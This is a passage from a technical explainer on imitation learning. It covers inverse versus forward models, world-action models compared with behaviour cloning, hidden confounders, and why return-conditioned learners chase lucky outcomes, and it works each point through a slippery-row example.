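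*Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that an inverse model retrained only on the learner's latest runs tends to get worse in the first rounds, when those runs contain misleading actions. Keeping the older data helps prevent this but makes $q$ change more slowly. On the row, mixing the first policy's data with an equal amount of the original random data would bring $q$ to 0.73 in the second round instead of 0.79.

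### When the outcomes identify the actions

A learner that knows the forward model can also calculate the expert's policy directly. On the slippery row, an expert who chooses "right" with probability $q$ moves the block right with probability

$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

so $q = (p - 0.2)/0.6$. For $p = 0.8$ this gives $q = 1$. Single transitions are ambiguous, but their frequencies are not.

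In general, the outcome predictor's formula, $p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives one equation for each possible next state. Any action distribution can be recovered from $p(s' \mid s)$ if the actions' outcome distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. Suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ give the same $p$. Subtracting their equations gives $\sum_a (\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s))\, P(s' \mid s, a) = 0$ for every $s'$. Because the outcome distributions are linearly independent, this holds only if every difference is zero.

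The condition is also necessary. Suppose some weights $c_a$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_a c_a P(s' \mid s, a) = 0$ for every $s'$. Summing over $s'$ shows that the weights add up to zero. Adding a small multiple of them to a policy that uses every action then gives a different policy with the same outcome distribution.

A third action breaks the condition on the row. Suppose "drift" moves the block right or left with probability 0.5 each, which is the average of the distributions for "right" and "left". An expert who always drifts, one who picks "right" or "left" by a coin toss, and one who uses all three actions equally often all produce the same distribution of recordings, so no amount of video can distinguish them. Expectation-maximisation that starts with equal probabilities for the three actions will keep those probabilities, even if the expert always drifts.

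Some policies can still be identified from their outcomes. If the block moves right 80% of the time, the expert must always have chosen "right", because any use of the other actions would lower that percentage. But the condition requires that every policy an expert might have be recoverable, which is impossible if there are more actions than possible next states.

*Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2023) also uses a forward model. The learner first trains the model on its own past experience, then looks for the policy that makes the expert's recordings, which contain no actions, most probable under that model. On two simulated bodies, it did better in most settings than the 2018 method without retraining, especially when the past experience came from a different task, such as walking when the demonstrations showed running.

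Bayes' rule gives one reason for this advantage, since an action's effects do not depend on how often the learner previously chose it. But performance fell sharply when the team removed the forward model's learned internal state and made the model predict observations directly, so using a forward model instead of an inverse one explains only part of the gain.

In practice, the method maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recordings. On a fully visible row, the bound averages the log-probabilities of the separate actions, so it is linear in $q$ and has its maximum at one end. The learner would correctly imitate an expert who always chooses "right", but it would also always choose "right" if the expert did so in only 70% of steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the most probable actions need not be the true ones when outcomes are ambiguous. They think this could help,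 because a different sequence of actions may reproduce the demonstration better.

### Matching the whole distribution

To reproduce the expert's state trajectories, the learner doesn't need to know the expert's actions. It needs a policy $\pi_L$ that produces the same distribution of next states. Let $P_L(s' \mid s, a)$ describe the effects of the learner's own actions, which may differ from the expert's, and suppose that

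$$\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid s)\, P_L(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s)$$

for every next state $s'$ and every state $s$ that the expert can reach. Suppose also that both begin from the same distribution of starting states. Then every state trajectory has the same probability for the learner as for the expert.

The proof is by induction on the length of the trajectory. Trajectories of length one contain only the starting state, so their probabilities agree. Now assume that the probabilities agree for all trajectories of length $t$. If $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ has probability zero for the expert, it also has probability zero for the learner, and so does every continuation. If its probability is positive, the expert can reach $s_t$, and the matching condition gives

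$$\Pr\nolimits_L(s_1, \ldots, s_{t+1}) = \Pr\nolimits_L(s_1, \ldots, s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \Pr\nolimits_E(s_1, \ldots, s_{t+1}).$$

The probabilities therefore agree for length $t+1$, and so for every length. If the expert's choices depend on earlier states too, the same proof works with the whole history in place of $s_t$.

Tow and colleagues' claim therefore still holds when outcomes are random, provided that the learner predicts and matches whole distributions of outcomes and that its actions can produce them. In the example with "drift", a learner that uses all three actions equally will reproduce the trajectories of an expert who only drifts. States that the expert can never reach don't matter, because a learner that matches the distributions exactly never reaches them either.

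A state that the expert can reach may still be missing from the recordings. The expert visits the cell next to the pit in about 6% of runs, so twenty recorded runs have a 28% chance of missing it. The proof still requires a correct prediction there. If the learner starts in a state the expert could never reach, the condition must hold in that state and in every state that can follow it.

The learner's actions also limit what it can match. Suppose its motor is weaker, so that "right" succeeds with probability 0.7 and "left" is again the mirror image. By mixing the two actions, it can move right with any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but not 0.8. A learner whose actions never slip can match 0.8, but only by choosing "left" in one step out of five, and 1.5% of its runs will then end in the pit. If it aimed to move right at every step, it would avoid the pit and do better than the expert,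 but it would no longer be imitating the expert's behaviour.

*Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) turns distribution matching into a training method called FORM. One outcome predictor, $p_E$, learns from the expert's recordings, and a second, $p_L$, learns from the learner's own runs. The learner practises in the environment and receives the reward

$$r = \log p_E(s' \mid s) - \log p_L(s' \mid s)$$

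for each transition. Added up over a run, the average reward is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The method needs neither an inverse model nor deterministic transitions.

A learner whose actions never slip needs the second term. With only the first term, its average reward on the row (using natural logarithms) would be $-0.22$ for always moving right and $-0.50$ for matching the expert's 80%, so it would learn to always move right. With both terms, always moving right still gets $-0.22$, but matching the expert gets 0.

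FORM's reward also differs from GAIfO's in unfamiliar states. GAIfO trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and its reward depends on both the current state and the move that follows. A learner in a state missing from the demonstrations therefore gets a very low reward whatever it does next. FORM compares only the next-state probabilities given the current state, so the learner can still earn a good reward by continuing as the expert would. But FORM's prediction of how the expert would continue from such a state is an extrapolation.

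The tests used 13 simulated movement tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. On the task of making a two-legged body run, the expert scored 952, FORM 942 and the 2018 inverse-model method 39. Behaviour cloning, which was given the expert's actions, scored 109. GAIfO with an added penalty to steady its classifier scored 948, so predicting outcomes was not necessary to do well. FORM and GAIfO also practised in the environment after seeing the demonstrations, which behaviour cloning did not, and this may account for much of their lead over it. The simulator adds no random slips to the actions, so the tests did not measure how well the methods distinguish slips from chosen actions.

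### Actions that leave no trace in the recordings

Matching trajectories is not enough if the actions themselves matter. Suppose each push on the row uses one unit of battery charge and "drift" uses none. The expert who always drifts uses no charge, while the learner that picks the three actions equally often uses two units every three steps on average, even though their trajectories have the same distribution.

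Unobserved changes can have later effects too. If repeated pushes overheat a motor that the camera doesn't show, the block's position no longer fully describes the state. The learner may match the expert for a hundred steps and then stop when its motor fails. Only recordings that continue past the failure could reveal the difference, because the outcome probabilities would then depend on the history. If "drift" stops working on a different board, policies that used to produce identical trajectories will also diverge there.

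Yang and colleagues measure what the recordings leave open. Let $\rho(s, a)$ be how often a policy visits a state and takes an action there, with later steps counting for less, and let $\rho(s, s')$ be the same for transitions. If the learner and the expert share the same environment, then

$$D\big(\rho_L(s,a), \rho_E(s,a)\big) = D\big(\rho_L(s,s'), \rho_E(s,s')\big) + D\big(h_L(a \mid s,s'), h_E(a \mid s,s')\big),$$

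where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $h_L$ and $h_E$ are inverse models for the learner's and the expert's behaviour. The last term, which they call inverse dynamics disagreement, is the difference in actions that remains when the transitions already match. Take an expert who uses the three actions equally often and a learner that always drifts. Their transitions are identical, so the first term on the right is zero, but the disagreement is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

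The team tested the idea on a grid where a block could make the same move in several ways, such as walking or jumping. When only one action produced each move, a method given the expert's actions and one given only the transitions earned the same reward. The gap in reward grew as the researchers added equivalent actions.

Their own method matches transitions and also rewards random behaviour, because randomness lowers an upper limit on the disagreement. In a task with a simulated four-legged body, it scored 2,800, compared with 563 for the 2018 inverse-model method and −1,415 for GAIfO. A method that saw the expert's actions scored 5,509. Rewarding randomness narrows the gap in such tasks, but it cannot reveal which actions the expert took. On the row with "drift", the most random policy that matches the recordings uses all three actions equally, whether or not the expert ever used the other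 two.

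## A proof that predicting first and copying actions have the same target

One learner on the slippery row drew an outcome from the outcome predictor and then an action from an inverse model. When the inverse model had learned from the expert's own actions, this learner reproduced the expert exactly. In August 2026, Yu proved that this holds in general. He was studying world-action models, robot systems that predict what the camera will see next and derive an action from the prediction. He asked whether the prediction gives them any ability that behaviour cloning lacks when both learn from the same recordings.

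Let $h$ be the history, which is everything the learner has observed and done so far, and let $y$ be an outcome, such as the next state or the next second of video. Yu compares three learners:

- Behaviour cloning learns the probabilities $p(a \mid h)$ and draws an action from them.
- An imitating world-action model learns an outcome predictor $p(y \mid h)$ and an inverse model $p(a \mid h, y)$. It draws an outcome, then an action to go with it.
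- A planner learns a forward model. It also needs a goal, in the form of a score for each outcome, and takes the action with the best expected score.

A cloning network and a world-action model both assign a probability to every action in every history. If those probabilities are the same, the two produce the same trajectories with the same frequency in any environment. A world-action model can also mimic any cloned policy by always predicting the same dummy outcome and using an inverse model that ignores it. Predicting first therefore adds no new behaviour, provided that both learners can represent every policy. Networks of limited size may not be able to, and Yu accepts that one design could then express a useful policy more compactly than the other.

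### Summing over the outcomes

The two imitators could still learn different policies from the same recordings. Yu shows that with exact training they don't. With unlimited data, the lowest expected training loss belongs to the true probabilities, so the outcome predictor becomes $p(y \mid h)$ and the inverse model becomes $p(a \mid h, y)$. The probability that the world-action model takes action $a$ is then

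$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y) = \sum_y p(a, y \mid h) = p(a \mid h).$$

Multiplying the probability of an outcome by the probability of the action given that outcome gives the probability of both together. The outcomes cover every way the action can occur, so summing these products over all outcomes gives the action's probability, $p(a \mid h)$, which is what behaviour cloning learns. The calculation uses no facts about the environment, so it holds whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic.

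The expert on the slippery row who chooses "right" in 70% of steps provides a check. An action moves the block in the intended direction with probability 0.8, which gives these joint probabilities:

| | Block moves right | Block moves left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses "right" | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Expert chooses "left" | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Behaviour cloning learns the totals on the right. The outcome predictor learns the totals at the bottom, and the inverse model learns each action's share of each column. After a move to the right, the inverse model gives "right" a probability of $0.56/0.62 \approx 0.90$, and after a move to the left, $0.14/0.38 \approx 0.37$. The world-action model therefore chooses "right" with probability $0.62 \times 0.90 + 0.38 \times 0.37 = 0.70$, the same as the clone. Without slips, the table would have 0.70 and 0.30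 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the result would be the same.

The equality depends on several assumptions:

- Both learners have the same recordings, including the expert's actions, and carry out no trials of their own.
- Both receive the same information when they act.
- Their models can represent the true probabilities, and training finds them exactly.
- The world-action model draws its outcome from the whole learned distribution. If it always took the most probable outcome, it would no longer match the clone.

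The learner whose inverse model came from random actions violates the first of these, and so does Tow and colleagues' robot, which had no record of the person's actions.

### Small errors over a long run

Real training is never exact, so Yu also limits how far two imperfect imitators can drift apart. Let $e$ be the sum of three errors, those of the outcome predictor, the inverse model and the clone, each measured as a total variation distance from the true probabilities. While the two learners share the same history, their random draws can be paired so that they take the same action with probability at least $1 - e$. If they do, the environment's response can be the same for both too. A whole run of $T$ steps then agrees with probability at least $(1-e)^T$, and the distance between the two trajectory distributions is at most

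$$1 - (1 - e)^T.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ this is about 0.63, so the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, could differ by as much as 0.63. It falls to about 0.10 with $T = 10$ and the same error, or with $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$.

No smaller limit would hold in general. Suppose one learner always pushes right and the other pushes up in 1% of steps. Over a hundred steps, the first never pushes up and the second does so at least once in 63% of runs, a difference of 0.63. Their success rates may be much closer if an occasional push up does little harm.

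The error has to stay below $e$ in every history that either learner can reach. Tests on fresh recordings of the expert don't establish this. On the board, two learners might disagree in 1% of steps in the upper two rows and in every step in the bottom row. If a stray push can take the block to the bottom row, the only valid $e$ is 1, which makes the limit useless.

The exact theorem covers only histories that can occur in the demonstrations, whereas Tow and colleagues make a claim about all states. The theorem therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that predicting outcomes generalises better to unseen states.

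### A switch that only the expert sees

Even in familiar states, hidden information can make an imitator with the right action probabilities fail, as the invisible pane of glass did. Suppose the learner moves the block on the slippery row with two buttons, L and R, and a switch under the table is set at random before each run. In one position, R moves the block right with probability 0.8 and L moves it left with probability 0.8. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The expert sees the switch and always presses the button more likely to move the block right, so the block falls into the pit in only 1.5% of runs. The recordings show the block and the buttons but not the switch.

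In half of the recorded runs the expert presses only R, and in the other half only L. A clone that takes the history into account learns to pick a button at random, with equal odds, and keep pressing it. This matches the probabilities in the recordings, but the clone's choice is independent of the switch. In half of its runs the clone picks the right button and does as well as the expert. In the other half it pushes the block the wrong way and loses 98.5% of the time. Overall, half of its runs end in the pit. By Yu's identity, an exact world-action model does no better.

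Yu therefore adds an assumption, behaviour sufficiency, to extend the equality from actions to the expert's trajectories. It requires the history to contain everything the expert used to choose an action. Without this assumption, the two imitators still match each other but may not match the expert.

The clone makes this mistake even though the block's movements would soon reveal the switch. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why it ignores them. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings every opened box contains the prize. A model of these recordings opens either box with probability one half. After choosing a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, instead of with the correct probability of one half, because it treats its own guess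 as if an informed expert had made it.

The same happens on the row. Suppose the learner presses L and the block moves left. If the expert had pressed L, the buttons would have to be swapped and the leftward move a slip. But the learner pressed L at random, so only the block's movement is evidence about the buttons. The block moves left with probability 0.8 if the buttons are normal and 0.2 if they are swapped. Starting from even odds, the buttons are therefore normal with probability 0.8, and a learner that reasoned this way would press R next with probability 0.8.

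The learner has to treat its own past actions as causal interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which are choices imposed from outside that carry no information about hidden causes. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If a learner counts its own pulls as evidence, pulling an arm multiplies by six the odds that it is the best arm rather than any particular other. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by three. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the learner becomes more confident in an arm each time it fails to pay out.

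In one printed run of twenty pulls, such a learner pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. Two of its three runs settled on a wrong arm. When the learner treated its past actions as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure the effect, but the odds explain the pattern.

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues train the learner with an expert who knows the hidden information and says what they would do after each of the learner's own choices. Recordings alone are not enough because they are ambiguous. On the row, they are consistent with a hidden switch, but also with a machine on which both buttons move the block right with probability 0.8 and the expert picks a favourite button for each run. Keeping to one button is harmless on that machine but disastrous if there is a hidden switch. The problem largely disappears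 when the observations reveal the hidden information, for example if a lamp in view of the camera shows the switch's position.

Sometimes the hidden information is which expert was acting. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, considers recordings pooled from several experts without their names. The experts' habits affect both the states they reach and the actions they take there, so a clone can mistake the habits of whoever tends to reach a state for the effect of the state itself. To correct for this, Cho proposes using a learned forward model to weight each example in inverse proportion to the probability of the transition that led to its state.

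This would target the average behaviour of all the experts, and it works only if each state could have followed any earlier state and action, which is impossible on a board where the block moves one cell at a time. Also, the forward model's probability is inside the logarithm in Cho's final training formula, where it adds only a constant, so the best policy is the same as without the correction.

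### Predicting the effect of another action

Unlike an imitator, a planner needs to know what would have happened under other actions. An outcome predictor can't provide this, because it gives the same prediction whichever action the planner is considering.

The outcome predictor and the inverse model together contain more. Yu points out that, for any action the expert sometimes takes,

$$p(y \mid h, a) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y)}{p(a \mid h)}.$$

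In the table, this means dividing each row by its total. The top row gives $0.56/0.70 = 0.8$ and $0.14/0.70 = 0.2$, the true effects of "right", and the bottom row gives those of "left". An exact world-action model can therefore be used to compute a forward model of the actions in the recordings, but imitation discards this information by summing over the outcomes.

The recovered probabilities describe what followed when the expert took an action. They describe what will follow when the planner takes it only if three conditions hold. The action must have the same effect whoever chooses it. The expert must have had a positive probability of taking it after the same history. And, given that history, no hidden cause may influence both the expert's choice and the outcome.

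If the expert never takes an action, there is nothing to divide. Hidden causes are harder to notice, because every action may appear in the recordings. In Yu's example, the expert sees a coin and presses button 1 for heads and button 0 for tails. A lamp lights up whenever the expert presses button 1. Either the button controls the lamp, or the coin does and the button does nothing. The recordings are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which is true. But if someone presses button 1 without seeing the coin, the lamp will light up every time in the first case and half of the time in the second.

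A camera that misses part of the situation causes this problem only if the expert acts on the missing part. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reaches the same conditions for robots that handle objects and separates two cases. If neither the camera nor the expert can detect an object's weight, the recordings still give the correct average effect of each push. Those averages can be wrong if the expert feels the weight and pushes accordingly. Even without hidden causes, the recordings don't show what a different push would have done on the same occasion. For example, two pushes that each succeed half of the time might succeed on the same occasions or on opposite ones. A planner that maximises an average score doesn't need this information.

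In practice, a network that takes the action as an input can still learn to ignore it if the expert rarely tries different actions in a given state. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, looked for this in forward models trained on expert recordings. In one task, the expert moves towards a T-shaped block and pushes it to a target. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was more uniform, though this does not prove that the predictions were wrong.

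Tests on new goals, such as avoiding the block instead of pushing it, measured the errors directly. The states and actions each appeared in the recordings, but rarely together. Some models received the true positions of the objects instead of images, so errors in image processing could not explain their failures. When the new goal required contact with objects, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. The increase was far smaller for movement through free space.

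### Choosing by consequences

Yu uses a pair of machines to measure how much reward a learner can lose when an action is missing from the recordings. Each machine has two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Button 1 gives 1 on one machine and 0 on the other. The expert always presses button 0, so the recordings are the same for both machines, and a learner has to choose a button without knowing which machine it is using.

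Regret is the difference between the best possible average payoff and the learner's. If the learner presses button 1 with probability $p$, its regret is $(1-p)/2$ on the machine where button 1 pays and $p/2$ on the other. The worst-case regret is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 0.25, so no learner that has only the recordings can guarantee less. Both imitators always press button 0, so their regret is 0.5 on the machine where button 1 pays. A single trial of button 1 identifies the machine, so the learner can then choose with no regret. Yu counts this trial as part of training and excludes any payoff lost in it from the regret. Because the improvement comes from the trial, a learner that predicts futures without trying button 1 does not get it.

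The expert who chooses "right" in 70% of steps on the slippery row uses both actions, and there is no hidden switch, so a learner can recover the effects of both actions from the recordings without an experiment. If it also has the goal of reaching the right end, it will always choose "right" and lose 1.5% of its runs to the pit, compared with 18.7% for the expert and both exact imitators. Yu proves more generally that a planner with an exact forward model and exact optimisation performs as well as the best available policy.

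The planner has then stopped imitating. Its trajectories differ from the expert's, and they count as better only because someone supplied a goal that isn't in the recordings. If the expert sometimes went left to let another block pass, the planner's improvement would be a mistake. Whether a learner with a forward model imitates or pursues its own goal depends on its target. Tow and colleagues' robot also used a forward model to compare candidate actions, but it was still imitating because its target was the outcome predicted for the person.

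Yu assumes unlimited data. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026), published a month earlier, compares planning and imitation when data is limited and there are many tasks with different goals in the same environment. A recorded transition helps the planner with every task because it shows how the environment works, while an expert's action shows only what to do in one task. With $K$ training episodes in total, the planner's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which the average shortfall grows with the number of tasks, up to the maximum possible.

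The advantage may appear only after a very large number of tasks. The analysis requires at least about $H^4 |S| |A| / \epsilon$ tasks, where $H$ is the length of a run, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall. For runs of 10 steps with 7 states, 2 actions and a shortfall of 0.1, this is 1.4 million tasks, ignoring constants. The planner must be able to score outcomes in tasks it has never met. It also explores the environment, while the imitator only watches, so the result reflects a difference in data as well as in method.

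Another result in the same analysis holds regardless of the amount of data. In some families of tasks, the best action switches back and forth many times as the goal varies. A simple formula can describe the environment and the goals, but a policy limited to similarly simple formulas can't represent all the switches. The planner doesn't have this problem because it computes the best action separately for each goal. This is consistent with Yu's theorem, under which policies are equivalent only when the learners can represent all of them.

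### Where prediction can still help imitation

Although the targets are equal, predicting first could still make imitation easier to learn. During training, the inverse model receives the outcome as well as the history, which reduces its uncertainty about the action. For the expert who chooses "right" 70% of the time, the uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to 0.65 on the slippery row, and to zero if the block never slips. But when the learner acts, the outcome has not happened yet, so the learner has to predict it. Without more data or a better way of learning, predicting first only moves the difficulty from the inverse model to the outcome predictor.

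Video can supply both. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 survey, explains that direct policies in robotics usually start from a network trained on images and text, then learn only from recorded actions. World-action models usually start from a network trained to generate video, then learn from future observations as well as actions. *World Pilot* (2026) argues that a network can learn how scenes change and how objects behave in contact from video, but not from captioned images.

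This kind of benefit may not require a robot to predict anything while it acts. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, lists methods that use prediction during training to shape a policy's internal features, then choose actions without predicting the future. If such methods do as well as those that predict first, the benefit comes from what the network learned in training, which would be consistent with Yu's equality.

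However, features that are better for prediction are not always better for action. To predict the next picture of a table, a network has to represent the tablecloth, even though the tablecloth doesn't affect how the expert stacks blocks. *CausalWAM* (2026) warns that a flexible network can base its actions partly on such details and still fit the demonstrations equally well. The network may then fail when the tablecloth changes.

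The strongest argument for prediction is that it can use recordings without actions, which breaks Yu's assumption that both learners use the same data. Suppose the block never slips, and there are 10 recordings with actions and 10,000 without for the cell where the expert chooses "right" 70% of the time. A clone that uses only the 10 recordings with actions will typically misjudge this percentage by about 14 points. An outcome predictor that uses all the recordings will typically misjudge it by about half a point. The predictor needs the recordings with actions only to learn which push causes which movement, and one example of each push is enough.

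The videos may also include states missing from the recordings with actions. Suppose that, on the three-row board, only the videos show the expert working in the bottom row. For the clone, that row is an unseen state. The outcome predictor has learned from it and can correctly predict a move to the right. The inverse model still has to extrapolate, but only the effect of a push, not what the expert wants. Its extrapolation is correct if a push to the right moves the block right in the bottom row, as it does in the other two.

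## A gamble in which the learner aims for a lucky outcome

A learner that predicts an outcome before choosing an action reproduces the expert's choices only if it samples that outcome from the full predicted distribution. But users often want a particular result, such as a win, and an outcome-conditioned policy lets them ask for it. The policy uses a model trained to predict the recorded player's action from the state and the result that eventually followed. At run time, the user specifies a good result, and the learner takes the action the model predicts.

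In return-conditioned learning, the result is the return, the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 as "upside-down reinforcement learning". In 2021 Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, which applies the type of network used in language models to recorded sequences of returns, states and actions. They wrote in their abstract that it "simply outputs the optimal actions" (quoted in Russo, 2026, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it more modestly as close to behaviour cloning with a desired return as an extra input.

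### A safe payment and a risky one

Suppose a game has a single move. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 5 with probability 0.2 and $-5$ otherwise, so its average reward is $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 5 = -3$. The recorded player picks each action half of the time and averages $-1$.

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the player's policy and $z$ the return that the user asks for. With unlimited recordings, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, the learner's policy is

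$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}.$$

For $z = 5$, the risky action gets probability $0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.1 = 1$. Every recorded payoff of 5 followed the risky action, so the learner gambles every time. Its average payoff is $-3$, lower than that of the player it learned from. The model correctly predicts which action came before a 5, but the user needed to know which payoffs come after each action. More recordings would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

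Asking for 1 would give the safe action every time. But according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start a decision transformer with a target above the highest theoretically possible return, although targets that are too high or too low impair its performance. In the game, no recording matches a request for 6, so the formula divides zero by zero and the learner's choice depends on how its network extrapolates.

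The same method works well when the payoffs are certain. If the risky action always paid 5, a request for 5 would select it and the learner would get 5. If it always lost 5, the best payoff in the recordings would be 1, and a request for 1 would select the safe action.

This extends to longer runs. Suppose that every action has a fixed reward and a fixed next state, and that some recorded runs from the current state had a return of $z$. A learner with target $z$ takes the first action of one of those runs and receives the reward $r$. Recorded runs from the next state had a return of $z - r$, so the learner changes its target to $z - r$ and chooses again. By the end of the run, it has earned exactly $z$. If the recordings include the best possible return, a learner that starts with that return as its target will earn it.

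### A gambling experiment and a different label

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a decision transformer on a similar game with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The recordings contain 100,000 steps by a player who chose actions at random.

One of the gambles pays 1 in half of its runs, but its average return is $-2.5$. A request for 1 matches wins from this gamble as well as safe payments, so an exact learner gambles in a third of its runs and averages $-0.17$. A modest request doesn't solve the problem here. At its best target, the trained decision transformer averaged $-0.02$ over three training runs. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average return of each action, scored the maximum of 1.

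In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer won 57% of games at its best target, while conservative Q-learning won 70%. The decision transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues also prove that a learner can reliably produce a requested result if and only if the result carries no information about chance. This means that once the actions are known, the result doesn't help predict how the environment responded. A payoff of 5 reveals that the gamble succeeded, so the learner can't reliably produce it. The learner can reliably produce the result "the player gambled", because it depends only on the player's action.

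Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with a label of the second kind. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Training favours clusters that help to predict the player's actions and penalises those that help a second network to predict the environment's responses. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its cluster and trains the policy on these labels. In the game with one safe and one risky action, the ideal clusters are the safe runs, with an average of 1, and the risky runs, with an average of $-3$. The highest label is 1, so asking the policy for the highest label produces the safe action.

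ESPER scored 1 in the gambling experiment and won 81% of the puzzle games. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment. Paster and colleagues warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings, and that the same recordings can yield different clusters.

### How little chance is little enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured how much chance a return-conditioned learner can tolerate. Let a run have $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Suppose that every action has a usual result and that chance produces a different one with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that, from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs earned the requested return, and that the learner lowers its target by each reward it receives. Its average return then falls short of the request by at most

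$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

For runs of ten steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this limit is 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is 12, which is more than the maximum return and so provides no guarantee.

A small amount of chance can greatly lower the learner's average reward if the player rarely chose well. In one of the paper's examples, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one gives 1 with probability 0.1, and both give 0 otherwise. The player chose the good action only 10% of the time, so wins from good choices and lucky wins from bad ones are equally common in the recordings, at 9% of runs each. A learner asked for a reward of 1, the only alternative to 0, chooses each action half of the time and averages 0.5 instead of the good action's 0.9.

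When a task involves no chance, the limit is zero, but the recordings must still contain the requested return. The paper constructs a deterministic task in which the returns that distinguish the better first move occur only if the player makes an unlikely choice about $H/2$ times in a row. A learner would need on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs, or ten billion for runs of 20 steps. Dynamic programming avoids this by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, so it can combine good parts of different runs.

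In standard simulated tasks without random transitions, dynamic programming did better than return-conditioned learning on most datasets, most clearly in mazes. Return-conditioned learning did well on only 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen in a robot hand, which were good but covered few states.

### Defining success by the average

According to Russo, the learner counts on luck because its definition of success doesn't match the average reward. He analyses success conditioning, in which a learner keeps the successful runs and imitates the actions in them. He rescales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff, which makes the definition match. He proves that imitating the successes exactly then never lowers the average reward.

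In the original game, the payoffs $-5$, 1 and 5 become 0, 0.6 and 1. Safe runs count as successes with probability 0.6, and risky runs with probability 0.2. Of the successes, $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ are safe runs, so a learner that imitates them averages 0 instead of the player's $-1$. If the learner records its own runs and repeats the procedure, the odds in favour of the safe action triple each round.

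| Runs that the learner imitates | Chooses the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | −1 |
| Those that paid 5 | 0% | −3 |
| Those that paid 1 or more | 83% | 0.33 |
| Successes under Russo's labels, one round | 75% | 0 |
| Successes under Russo's labels, four rounds | 98.8% | 0.95 |

A threshold of 1 does better than one round of Russo's labels, but any higher threshold leaves only the lucky gambles. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 slot machines. One machine reliably pays about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold helps at first, but raising it too far favours the volatile machines, and the learner then does worse than the player.

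In October 2026, *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) answered an open question by proving that repeated rounds always lead to the best policy in a broad class of environments, including stochastic ones. The one restriction is that the learner never discovers an action that the first policy never took. Progress can also be slow. If one machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, one round starting from equal use of both closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

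Repetition does not solve the problem for a learner that keeps targeting particular returns. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that such learners come close to the best behaviour when the environment is nearly deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can change their performance abruptly. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber acknowledged the limitation in 2019 and suggested using expected returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists the imitation of lucky runs as a fundamental limitation of return-conditioned learning.

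### Robots that ask for a better action than usual

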